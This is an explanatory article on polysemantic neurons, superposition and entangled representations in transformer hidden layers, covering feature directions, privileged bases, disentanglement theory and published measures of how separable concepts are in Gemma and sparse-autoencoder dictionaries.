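# Polysemantic Neurons and Entangled Representations in Transformer Hidden Layers

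## What a hidden layer holds

Polysemantic neurons and entangled representations make it hard to interpret the internals of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. A neuron is one of the many thousands of numbers that the network computes while producing an answer, and it is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. A feature is a property of a text that the model represents, such as "this text is French", and two features are entangled when a given method of reading or editing cannot separate them. Research on both problems belongs mostly to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside a network as well as its outputs.

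### From token to vector

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with that token's own list of numbers, learned in training. The list then goes through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. The list a layer holds for one token is called the hidden vector, or the activation. It has hundreds of entries in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

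Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something from the vector for the noun that "it" refers to. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Both parts compute an update and add it to the vector that was already there:

new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

The vector at any depth is the original token embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Information stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

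The MLP multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number separately. The classic choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A second matrix shrinks the result back to the width of the stream. The numbers after the nonlinear function and before the second matrix are the MLP neurons.

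Both the residual stream and the MLP's middle are dense, meaning that most of their entries are nonzero on most inputs. Each update to the stream comes from a matrix that generally affects every coordinate, so after a few dozen layers each coordinate is the sum of many contributions. In the MLP, density depends on the activation function. ReLU produces exact zeros, but SiLU, which Llama 3 and many other recent models use, multiplies each number by a factor between 0 and 1, so the output is exactly zero only if the input is.

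Many of those nonzero values hardly matter. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied on each pass through the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This raised the model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, by 2.9%. The result covers only one model, which already switches on only a few blocks of neurons per token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and found that some need a larger share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share falls with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. So fewer neurons in an MLP layer matter for a given token than a count of nonzero values suggests, but that still leaves many to explain.

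### Features as directions

If single entries rarely stand for one thing, what does? The usual answer is a direction. Suppose that whenever a text is French, the model adds some fixed vector to the hidden vector, and adds more of it the more strongly the feature is present. That fixed vector is the feature direction. With many features present at once, the hidden vector h is their sum:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

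Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ its strength on this input, zero when the feature is absent.

A case with two coordinates shows how this works. Let the direction for "French" be (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "formal" be (0.8, −0.6). A text with French at strength 2 and formality at strength 1 has the hidden vector

2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.0, 1.0).

Someone who looks only at the first coordinate sees 2.0 and cannot tell that 1.2 of it came from French and 0.8 from formality. But multiplying the vector entry by entry with the French direction and adding the results (the dot product) gives 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2.0, the correct strength for French. The dot product with the formality direction gives 1.0, which is also correct. These results are exact because the two directions are at right angles. The formula also allows directions that are not at right angles,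 and more directions than coordinates. A model may also store features along overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

Only the last step, from strengths to vector, is a plain sum. Detecting that a text is French takes nonlinear computation, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out. The paper's standard example of directions comes from word embeddings, an older technique that gives every word one fixed vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as one would expect if gender and royalty each had a direction.

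The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models work this way. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which some features are directions, from a strong form, in which all of them are. The weak form has plenty of support. Simple linear classifiers can detect many properties from hidden vectors, and adding a single direction to those vectors can change a model's behaviour predictably. Counterexamples to the strong form include features that occupy curved surfaces or several interacting subspaces, and computations that rely on nonlinear transformations. Barez and colleagues conclude that linearity is a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

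The strong form is also hard to test. Whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, and Elhage and colleagues note that even their own nonlinear examples can be interpreted as linear ones with more exotic features. There is no agreed definition of a feature. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as units that do not break down into simpler independent factors. Barez and colleagues instead require that a candidate feature predict the presence of the concept and that changing it change the model's behaviour accordingly. Even a candidate that passes both tests may be only part of how the model represents the concept. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that increases or decreases a model's refusals, but this does not rule out other structures that also carry refusal.

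The weak form is enough for most practical purposes. Someone who wants to detect French needs French to be a direction, but doesn't need to assume anything else.

### Where a single coordinate can mean something

The coordinates of a vector depend on a choice of axes, which mathematicians call a basis. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates but not the vector. We should therefore expect a single coordinate to have a meaning only if something in the network makes its axis special.

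Nothing in the design of the residual stream favours one set of coordinates over another, so Elhage and colleagues say it has no privileged basis. Layers only multiply the stream by matrices and add to it. One could apply any rotation to the stream, build the reverse rotation into every matrix that takes the stream as input and the same rotation into every matrix that adds to it, and the model would give the same outputs from entirely different coordinates. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each part of a layer, complicates this only slightly.

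The MLP's hidden layer does have a privileged basis, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes roughly (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves that unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The rotation changes the result, so the computation depends on these axes. Features may line up with them but need not. This is why Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates in a privileged basis, and hold that it only makes sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable in such a basis.

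It is thus reasonable to guess that each MLP neuron has one meaning, though the guess may turn out to be false. The transformer's design gives no reason to expect the same of each dimension of the residual stream.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, show that the number of units needed to account for a behaviour can depend heavily on where in the model those units are. They looked for the smallest set that accounts for picking "are" over "is" after "The parents". They ranked the units by estimated influence, kept the top ones, fixed all the others at their average values and checked whether the model still scored the right verb higher. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sets of MLP neurons that passed this test were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates in the MLP's output, which lies one matrix further on and shares the stream's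 axes. With a better ranking method, around 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. They hypothesise that the privileged basis explains the gap. Subject-verb agreement is a narrow test, but the neuron sets were also smaller in two Gemma 2 models.

Trained models depart in one respect from the theory that the residual stream's axes are arbitrary, which implies that large features should spread out over all of them. Tim Dettmers found that a few residual-stream coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates out of 1,280. They then trained versions of the model with random rotations between the stream and the layers. These versions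 learned just as well, and the outliers vanished from the stream. The main suspected cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so favours whatever axes the weights happen to use. Consistent with this, *S2D* (2026) cites work in which models trained with Adam developed extreme outlier channels, while models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent had much milder ones. A huge value on one stream coordinate is therefore poor evidence that the coordinate stands for anything.

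### Where the problem came from

The idea that a network might spread a concept over many units is older than deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues discussed such distributed representations in 1986, during a revival of connectionism, which models thought with networks of simple units. In 1990 Paul Smolensky formalized one version of the idea. As *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) restates it, the representation of "A and B" is the representation of A plus the representation of B. This is the formula for h above with every strength set to one.

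Image classifiers later provided some support for the opposite idea, that each unit represents one concept. Researchers found neurons for curves, dog heads and cars. They also found neurons that fit no single description, the most famous of which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For several years, neurons like these were the standard evidence that networks pack unrelated things together. Cammarata, one of the researchers who studied them, has since changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that the field, himself included, had misread the famous cases. He estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job, but he warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job.

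Word embeddings provided the clearest early demonstration that mixed vectors can be separated. The word "tie" has one vector but several senses, including an item of clothing, a drawn match and the act of fastening. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2018) proposes that a word's vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words. The paper proves this under a simple statistical model of text, with each weight equal to that sense's share of the word's occurrences.

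They also checked the claim against a known answer. They took pairs of unrelated words in Wikipedia, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word, and trained a vector for the invented word. If the claim was right, that vector would be the weighted sum of the two original vectors. With ten pairs, the cosine similarity between the predicted and trained vectors (1 means the same direction) was about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, enough to replace about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7, which is high for vectors with 300 dimensions.

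Recovering the senses from the mixture is harder, because one vector can be written as a sum of others in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by making all words share one list of about 2,000 directions and allowing each word at most five of them. An algorithm searched for the list and weights that rebuilt the word vectors with the least error. This technique, called sparse coding, has roots in neuroscience and image processing. For "tie", it returned directions close to "trousers" and "blouse"; "season" and "teams"; "scoreline" and "goalless"; "wires" and "cables"; and "operatic" and "soprano". The fifth looks like a mistake, and the last one or two directions for a word often were.

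In a further test, the method had to identify a word's true senses in a list of 20 candidates. When it selected four, 65% of its selections were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, about the level of non-native English speakers. Two thousand directions are far too few to cover all the senses in a dictionary, and allowing more than five per word mostly added noise. Still, the search recovered many senses from the vectors without using a dictionary. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train on transformer layers, apply the same idea to hidden vectors, where no one has a true list of features for comparison.

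### Two questions for any layer

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds the token "John" to the residual stream, although it looks polysemantic when judged by the inputs it responds to.

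Features that share coordinates can sometimes still be separated. In the two-coordinate example, each coordinate mixes French with formality, but two dot products recover both strengths exactly.

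## How polysemantic neurons differ from entangled features

The angles between feature directions mostly determine whether a method can separate features that share neurons. If the directions are at right angles, rotating the axes can give each feature its own coordinate, however many features each neuron responds to. If they are not, no rotation can do this, and recovering the features requires other methods, which sometimes fail.

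### Two features at right angles

A layer with two neurons could represent two unrelated features, "French" and "football". If French has the direction (1, 0) and football has (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees changes French to (0.71, 0.71) and football to (−0.71, 0.71).

| Text | Hidden vector before | Hidden vector after |
|---|---|---|
| French at strength 2 | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
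| Football at strength 1 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Both | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) |

After the rotation, both neurons respond to both features. The second neuron has high values for French texts on any subject and for football reports in any language, so it is polysemantic.

But the rotation has destroyed nothing. For the text with both features, the dot product with the new French direction is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and with the new football direction it is −0.5 + 1.5 = 1. Taking these two dot products amounts to rotating the vector back. Editing works too: subtracting the football direction once leaves (1.41, 1.41), the vector of a text that is only French. The neurons are polysemantic, and the features are not entangled for anyone who may read and edit along directions. (A ReLU neuron cannot hold the value −0.71, so this exact picture fits the residual stream better than the middle of an MLP.)

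Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, use the same rotation to show which facts about a layer depend on its coordinates. A neuron's response to a feature is the dot product of the feature direction with the neuron's axis. The axis stays where it is while the direction turns, so the response changes. In the example, the first neuron's response to one unit of football goes from 0 to −0.71. The dot product of two feature directions, also called their inner product, depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. A rotation turns both directions together and changes neither. For a rotation matrix R,

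(Rw₁) · (Rw₂) = w₁ᵀRᵀRw₂ = w₁ · w₂,

because RᵀR is the identity matrix. French and football have an inner product of 0 before the rotation and 0 after it.

### Three features in a plane

Now add a third feature, "legal", but keep two neurons. The most even arrangement puts the directions 120 degrees apart:

- French: (1, 0)
- football: (−0.5, 0.87)
- legal: (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair of the three feature directions in the plane has an inner product of −0.5, and no rotation changes this. For each feature to have its own neuron, all three directions would have to be mutually perpendicular, but a plane can hold only two such directions.

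Dot products now give false signals, called interference. A text with French at strength 1 and nothing else gives readings of 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other features. If strengths are never negative, a decoder (any procedure that turns a hidden vector into feature strengths) can recover the exact strengths here by replacing negative readings with zero. Shi and colleagues point out that this works at any strength, provided only one feature is present.

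When French has strength 1, football has strength 0.4 and the third feature is absent, the readings are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. Setting the negative readings to zero loses football. A better decoder subtracts the lowest reading from all three and divides by 1.5, which returns 1, 0.4 and 0. Each reading equals 1.5 times that feature's strength minus half the total of all the strengths. The absent feature's reading is therefore minus half the total, so subtracting it removes that term from every reading.

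No decoder is reliable when all three features are present. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give the same three directions to red, green and blue. A dark red, with one third red and no green or blue, then lands on the same point as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, so a decoder can't tell them apart. If every colour contains at most two of the three components, each point stands for exactly one colour.

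So whether the French, football and legal features are entangled depends on the readout and the texts. No set of three dot products can recover all three features correctly if they vary independently, but the subtracting decoder can recover them on texts that lack at least one.

### A definition of superposition

Many researchers use "superposition" simply to mean that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a more exact definition, which Shi and colleagues adopt. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

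1. Interference: the direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero inner product with that of at least one other feature in the set.
2. Recoverability: a single decoder recovers the value of every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance.

The measure of recovery is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the decoder) / (variance of the feature).

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the feature's average value. With a tolerance of 0.1, every feature in the set must score at least 0.9.

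The rotated pair of French and football features fails the interference condition, so it is not in superposition. Three feature directions 120 degrees apart meet the interference condition, and they also meet the recoverability condition if texts with all three features are rare enough.

The choice of decoder matters a great deal. In a still smaller example from Shi and colleagues, one neuron stores two features, each either present or absent, by taking the value of the first minus the value of the second. A decoder that maps +1 to the first feature and −1 to the second fails only when both are present and cancel. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, this decoder scores R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 for features that occur 5% of the time. The best linear decoder scores 0.5 no matter how rare the features are. Prieto and colleagues call such a case non-linear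 superposition. A low score from a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from hidden vectors, therefore does not prove that the layer lacks the property.

A linear decoder can sometimes recover features whose directions overlap. If two features in a plane are 60 degrees apart, reading each one along a direction perpendicular to the other recovers both exactly. When there are more features than dimensions, correlations between features can make interference, as defined here, useful to a model. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress records showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in Wikipedia passages. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, but because the words tend to occur together, the signal from one helped to rebuild the other.

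The two conditions do not require more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues measure this separately by counting the recoverable features per dimension. This number cannot exceed 1 when the feature directions are perpendicular. For the single neuron above, it is 2 if the decoder can be nonlinear, and 0 if the decoder must be linear and the tolerance is below one half.

All of this assumes that the feature directions are known. In toy models they are parameters that a researcher can look up, but in a trained transformer the researcher must first propose features and estimate their directions. A claim that a transformer layer is in superposition can be no more reliable than those estimates. The term "superposition" comes from the theory of linear systems, where adding two solutions gives another solution. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that the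 term has nothing to do with quantum entanglement here.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation, from superposition, which is one hypothesis to explain it. Researchers often treat the two as the same thing. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, and the post describes three other ways in which neurons could become polysemantic.

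**Perpendicular features off the neuron axes.** This is the 45-degree case. MLP neurons do have a privileged basis, so one might expect training to line features up with them. But training may settle for a solution that is good enough and happens to mix features, or let two correlated features share a neuron. The computation may also call for a mixture. The post's example is a network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. Since

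xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4,

a network can multiply by approximating two squares and subtracting. For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. The post's author trained a network with four ReLU neurons to multiply, and it learned roughly this method. Its neurons respond to sums and differences, so they look polysemantic to anyone who varies x and y one at a time. Yet there are only two quantities to represent and four neurons to do it. One could also say that x + y and x − y are the real features and that the neurons are perfectly clean, and the post grants that this is partly a matter of perspective.

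**Features that are not directions.** If a feature is a direction and its strength is a length, multiplying a layer's whole activation by a constant should change only how strong the features are, not which features are present. But in the image classifier InceptionV1, such scaling at one layer could change the final label from "cougar" to "fire screen", according to a result the post cites from the *Polytope Lens* paper. Superposition, as defined above, assumes that features are directions, so it cannot explain neurons that carry another kind of code. According to the post, such codes probably play a small part in language models, because linear methods work well there.

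A network could have polysemantic neurons without having any features at all, if it memorised answers the way a lookup table does. Theorists have constructed networks that store arbitrary labels in the binary digits of their weights and extract the right digits for each input. The neurons in such a network take part in many unrelated answers, but no reasonably short list of features describes them. These constructions often need weights more precise than a computer's number formats allow, so training is unlikely to find them. The post leaves open the possibility that a milder form appears when a network has to memorise large amounts of random data.

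Superposition may still be common. The post's author had no demonstration of any of the three routes in a real model and thought that superposition probably causes a substantial part of the observed polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has yet measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence for superposition. The difference matters in practice because if the features are perpendicular, finding the right rotation is enough to separate them. If there are more features than dimensions, no such rotation exists, and one needs a list of more directions than the hidden vector has dimensions.

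### Disentangled representations

The term "entangled" was used in research on disentangled representations, mostly of images, before it was applied to transformers. Researchers assumed that a few independent factors, such as an object's position and colour, generate the data. They wanted a network with one coordinate for each factor, so that changing one factor changes one coordinate. By this standard, French and football are entangled after the 45-degree rotation, even though two dot products separate them.

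Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can learn disentangled representations from unlabelled data alone without further assumptions. If two or more independent factors generate the data, infinitely many one-to-one transformations replace them with new factors that have the same distribution, although each new factor depends on every old one. The simplest case is two independent factors that follow bell curves of equal width. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives an identical cloud. A method given only the data cannot identify the original axes. Such transformations also exist for distributions that are not round, such as a uniform one, but they are more complicated than a rotation.

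They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets with known factors. The random seed and training settings affected the result more than the choice of method did, and the researchers could not pick out the well-disentangled models without looking at the true factors. They did not find that disentangled models needed fewer examples to learn later tasks. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), stresses that the numerical scores for disentanglement did not always agree.

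The theorem does not rule out methods that assume more about the data or the model. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) takes this approach for language models. It proves that if a text's vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, and the features are accessible from that vector in a precisely defined sense, then only one set of features fits. Tests on two large embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, gave results that the paper calls promising. The paper also notes that a conclusion this strong might count as evidence against the assumption. The result depends on that assumption, which is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, whose strong form has known counterexamples.

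Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, define disentanglement without requiring separate axes. They start from changes that leave an object's identity alone, such as moving it or changing its colour. A representation is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces and each kind of change affects only one of them. Any set of axes within a subspace will do. Under this definition, the rotated French and football features are disentangled, since each still has its own line. Rotations of an object around its three axes cannot be disentangled from one another, because the result depends on the order of the turns, so they have to share a subspace. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) adopts this definition to get around the impossibility result.

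Neither version helps much with superposition. According to the post on polysemanticity, disentanglement methods almost always assume far fewer factors than the model has dimensions, so they address the case where a rotation could separate the factors.

### Fractured entangled representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, apply "entangled" to the mechanisms inside a network. Under their Fractured Entangled Representation hypothesis, ordinary training tends to split the knowledge behind a single concept into disconnected, redundant pieces, and these pieces interfere with functions that should be independent of them. For example, the neurons in an image generator that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background.

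The main evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, and recording one neuron's value at every pixel produces a picture of what that neuron does. The comparison networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing parents from 15 images, after which an evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues took the networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple and converted each into an equivalent network with ordinary layers. They then gave a copy of each random weights and trained it to draw the same picture by gradient descent, the standard training method.

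The trained network produces a skull that looks the same as the evolved network's, but the two networks differ greatly inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, while in the trained one, the two halves become symmetrical only at the output, after 12 layers. The researchers then varied single weights. In the evolved skull network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth, and in the evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, changing any single weight produced meaningless distortions.

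They tested whether the trained network would look as orderly as the evolved one in rotated coordinates. Re-plotting each layer along its principal components, the perpendicular directions in which its values vary most, made the pictures only slightly tidier. They also varied weights along random directions, which is equivalent to rotating a layer at random and then varying one weight. The evolved network's skull still changed in sensible ways, while the trained network's skull still lost its shape. These tests don't cover every possible rotation, but they suggest that a simple rotation is unlikely to make the trained network orderly.

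The evidence covers only three pictures, and much of the comparison is by eye. Two later studies suggest that the result depends on how the networks are trained. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that gradient descent can produce partly orderly networks for the same pictures, but only at certain depths and after redundant neurons are removed, which in one case cut 5,477 weights to 343. In *Are UFOs Real?*, which shares two authors with the original paper, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) penalised a network for neuron patterns that a second small network could not compress. The resulting networks for the butterfly picture were visibly more regular inside.

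Kumar and colleagues are cautious about how far this carries over to large models. They call theirs a position paper and say it aims to "raise the possibility", but they do conclude that language models show behaviour suggestive of the problem. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, which they say could mean either that the separate mechanisms had merged or that more training data had covered the gap. An image generator from 2025 could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. They also cite other researchers' studies of model internals, including one which found that a network trained on the board game Othello relies on many narrow rules about particular squares.

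The behavioural examples are weak evidence about representations, because an inconsistent answer can have many causes and the skull experiment shows that outputs reveal little about a network's internal representations. Kumar and colleagues suggest that polysemanticity and superposition are probably consequences of fractured, entangled circuitry, but this remains a conjecture. Do and colleagues left transformers out of their study because nobody knows what an orderly solution would look like in one. Without a transformer counterpart to the evolved skull, it is hard to say how fractured a language model is.

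### The meanings compared

A claim that a layer is "entangled" could refer to any of the following, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

| Meaning | What is mixed | Does a rotation cure it? | What evidence would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic neuron | Several unrelated features in one neuron's responses | Yes, if the feature directions are perpendicular; otherwise not in general | Unrelated groups of inputs that each activate the neuron |
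| Superposition (Prieto and colleagues) | Feature directions that overlap | No | Nonzero inner products between known directions, and a stated decoder that recovers every value |
| Features entangled for a given readout or edit | The values that this readout returns, or the effects of this edit | Only if the method is limited to single neurons and the directions are perpendicular | Reading or editing one feature picks up or changes another |
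| Entangled factors, separate-axes version | Several factors in one coordinate | Yes, if the mixing is itself a rotation | Changing one known factor changes several coordinates |
| Entangled factors, subspace version (Higgins and colleagues) | Several kinds of change in one subspace | No; the choice of axes makes no difference | No split into subspaces gives each kind of change its own |
| Fractured entangled representation (Kumar and colleagues) | Mechanisms that should be independent | Not with the rotations tried on the skull network | Duplicate mechanisms for one concept, and small weight changes that disturb several properties at once |

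## Measuring how entangled a layer is

Most entanglement scores are based on individual neurons. They are easy to compute, but they depend on the choice of axes, so a layer can score badly even when its features separate perfectly along other directions. A more direct test is to edit one concept and measure what happens to the others.

### Counting shared neurons

The crudest measure lists the most active neurons for each concept and counts how many appear on every list. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, applied it to the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Their concepts are the labels in five collections of text. AG News, for example, sorts news stories into world, sports, business and science, and DBpedia sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes. For each label they took the 80 neurons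 with the highest average activation and computed

overlap = (neurons on every list) / (neurons on at least one list).

If two labels' lists of 80 neurons share 40, the overlap is 40/120, or 33%. A neuron here is a coordinate of the residual stream, so the model's design doesn't give it a meaning of its own.

They made the same calculation for sparse autoencoders trained on this layer. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each hidden vector as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Each direction belongs to one unit of the autoencoder, called a latent. The two main dictionaries have about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and the average number active per token, called L0, is 116 and 93 respectively.

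For part-of-speech labels, the overlap fell from about 38% in the layer to about 18% in the 16k dictionary. In the preprint of the same paper, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) used lists of 50 neurons and found that the overlap fell from about 30% to about 10% on AG News. In both versions, the 65k dictionary had less overlap than the 16k one on every dataset.

Percentages from different datasets are not comparable, because a neuron counts as shared only if it is on every class's list. A neuron that responds strongly to 13 of the 14 DBpedia classes does not count, which helps to explain why the layer's overlap on DBpedia is only about 9%. The outlier coordinates found in many residual streams may also raise the figures for the raw layer. A coordinate with a huge positive value on almost any text would be on every list, whatever the labels were.

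### Comparing distributions of activations

A neuron can be among the most active for several concepts and still have values that distinguish them. Suppose a neuron takes values near 50 on sports stories, near 90 on business stories and near zero on everything else. The overlap measure may count it as shared because it is among the most active neurons for both subjects, even though its value shows which of the two a story is about.

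Fereidouni and colleagues therefore compare the full distributions of a neuron's values. Let fᵢ be the distribution on texts with label i, and let M be the average of the k distributions. H stands for entropy, the uncertainty of a distribution in bits. The Jensen–Shannon divergence and the separability score are

JSD = H(M) − (1/k) × [H(f₁) + … + H(fₖ)]

separability = √(JSD / log₂ k).

The score is 0 if the neuron's values have the same distribution for every label and 1 if the distributions never overlap. A layer's score is the average over its neurons. Suppose a neuron's value is equally often 40 or 60 on the first of two labels, and equally often 60 or 90 on the second. Each distribution has an entropy of 1 bit. The average distribution has probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼ and an entropy of 1.5 bits, so JSD is 0.5 and the score is √0.5, or 0.71. Half of the time this neuron's value is 60,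 which gives no information about the label, so a score of 0.71 indicates less separation than it might seem to.

If all labels are equally common, the neuron's value provides a share of the information needed to identify the label equal to the ratio without the square root. On DBpedia, the layer scores 0.405, the 16k dictionary 0.621 and the 65k dictionary 0.680. Squared, these are the shares for a single neuron or latent with the same score, which come to 16%, 39% and 46%.

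In the published version of Fereidouni and colleagues' paper, both dictionaries score higher than the layer on all five datasets, and the wider dictionary always scores highest. In the preprint, the wider dictionary scored lower than the narrower one on two datasets. On SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the layer scored 0.183, the 16k dictionary 0.386 and the 65k dictionary only 0.219. The drop on the other dataset, which covers emotions, was very small and disappeared in the published version. The published version doesn't overturn the SST-2 result, because it replaced SST-2 and the other film-review dataset with parts of speech and named entities.

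The same goes for sparsity. In the published comparisons, when two dictionaries have the same width, the one with fewer active latents always separates the labels better. This was usually true in the preprint, but separability on SST-2 dropped by 18% when the number of active latents (L0) fell from 116 to 55.

The rule that a neuron automatically scores 1 if all its activations come from a single label probably favours sparse codes. A latent active on only a few texts can meet this condition by chance, but a dense coordinate cannot.

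A more basic limitation is that the score treats each neuron separately. If the French and football features from earlier are at right angles and have one neuron each, then comparing purely French texts with purely football texts gives an average separability of 1, because each neuron is positive for one group and zero for the other. After a 45-degree rotation, the first neuron is positive for French and negative for football, so it still separates them. The second is positive for both, and if both features have the same range of strengths, its separability is 0. The average falls to 0.5, so a residual stream can score low even when a linear readout separates its features easily. Fereidouni and colleagues compare the dictionaries with the layer's raw coordinates, but comparing them with probe directions would be a harder test.

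### Suppressing one concept

The same paper also tests whether separability is useful for editing. The model labels a text, and the researchers try to stop it from recognising one label, the target, while leaving the rest intact. They edit the last layer's vector at the one token where the model gives its answer. The score is

ΔAcc = (drop in accuracy on the target) − (average drop on the other labels).

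The simplest edit, full masking, sets the target's most active neurons to zero. The researchers' own method, called APP, edits each value according to how typical it is of the target. If x is the neuron's value and i the target, then

π = fᵢ(x) / [f₁(x) + … + fₖ(x)]

is the probability that x came from a text with the target label, if all labels are equally common. APP replaces x with (1 − π)x, but leaves it alone if it is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target's mean. If a value of 60 is three times as likely on sports stories as on all the other subjects put together, π is 0.75 and the value becomes 15. A value that is rare on sports stories hardly changes. In this way the edit makes use of neurons that several concepts share but use differently.

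APP scored higher in the dictionaries than in the raw layer in 38 of 40 comparisons, including those that used a similar score based on the model's confidence. Full masking did so in only 19 of 40. Masking the latents for one part of speech in the 65k dictionary lowered accuracy by 67.6 points on both the target and the other parts of speech, so it was not selective.

ΔAcc mixes up how strong an edit is with how selective it is. The paper's appendix gives the two drops separately, here for APP in percentage points:

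| Dataset | Raw layer: target | Raw layer: others | 65k dictionary: target | 65k dictionary: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 27.6 | 5.1 | 58.1 | 27.8 |
| AG News | 35.6 | 0.8 | 62.4 | 2.2 |
| Emotions | 6.6 | 1.5 | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| DBpedia | 12.6 | 1.3 | 41.1 | 1.2 |
| Named entities | 9.2 | 1.2 | 54.1 | 3.3 |

On DBpedia the dictionary is clearly better, with over three times the effect on the target and no more damage elsewhere. On AG News most of the gain comes from a stronger edit, since editing the raw layer already left the other subjects almost unaffected. On parts of speech I'd call the dictionary's edit stronger but not cleaner, because it has the higher ΔAcc (0.302 against 0.224) but does over five times as much damage to the other labels.

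Damage to the model's general abilities, measured by perplexity, also varied. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. On four of the five datasets, APP raised Gemma's perplexity less in this dictionary than in the raw layer. In a second model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, perplexity rose by 1.3 to 7.1 with the dictionary and by at most 0.27 without it.

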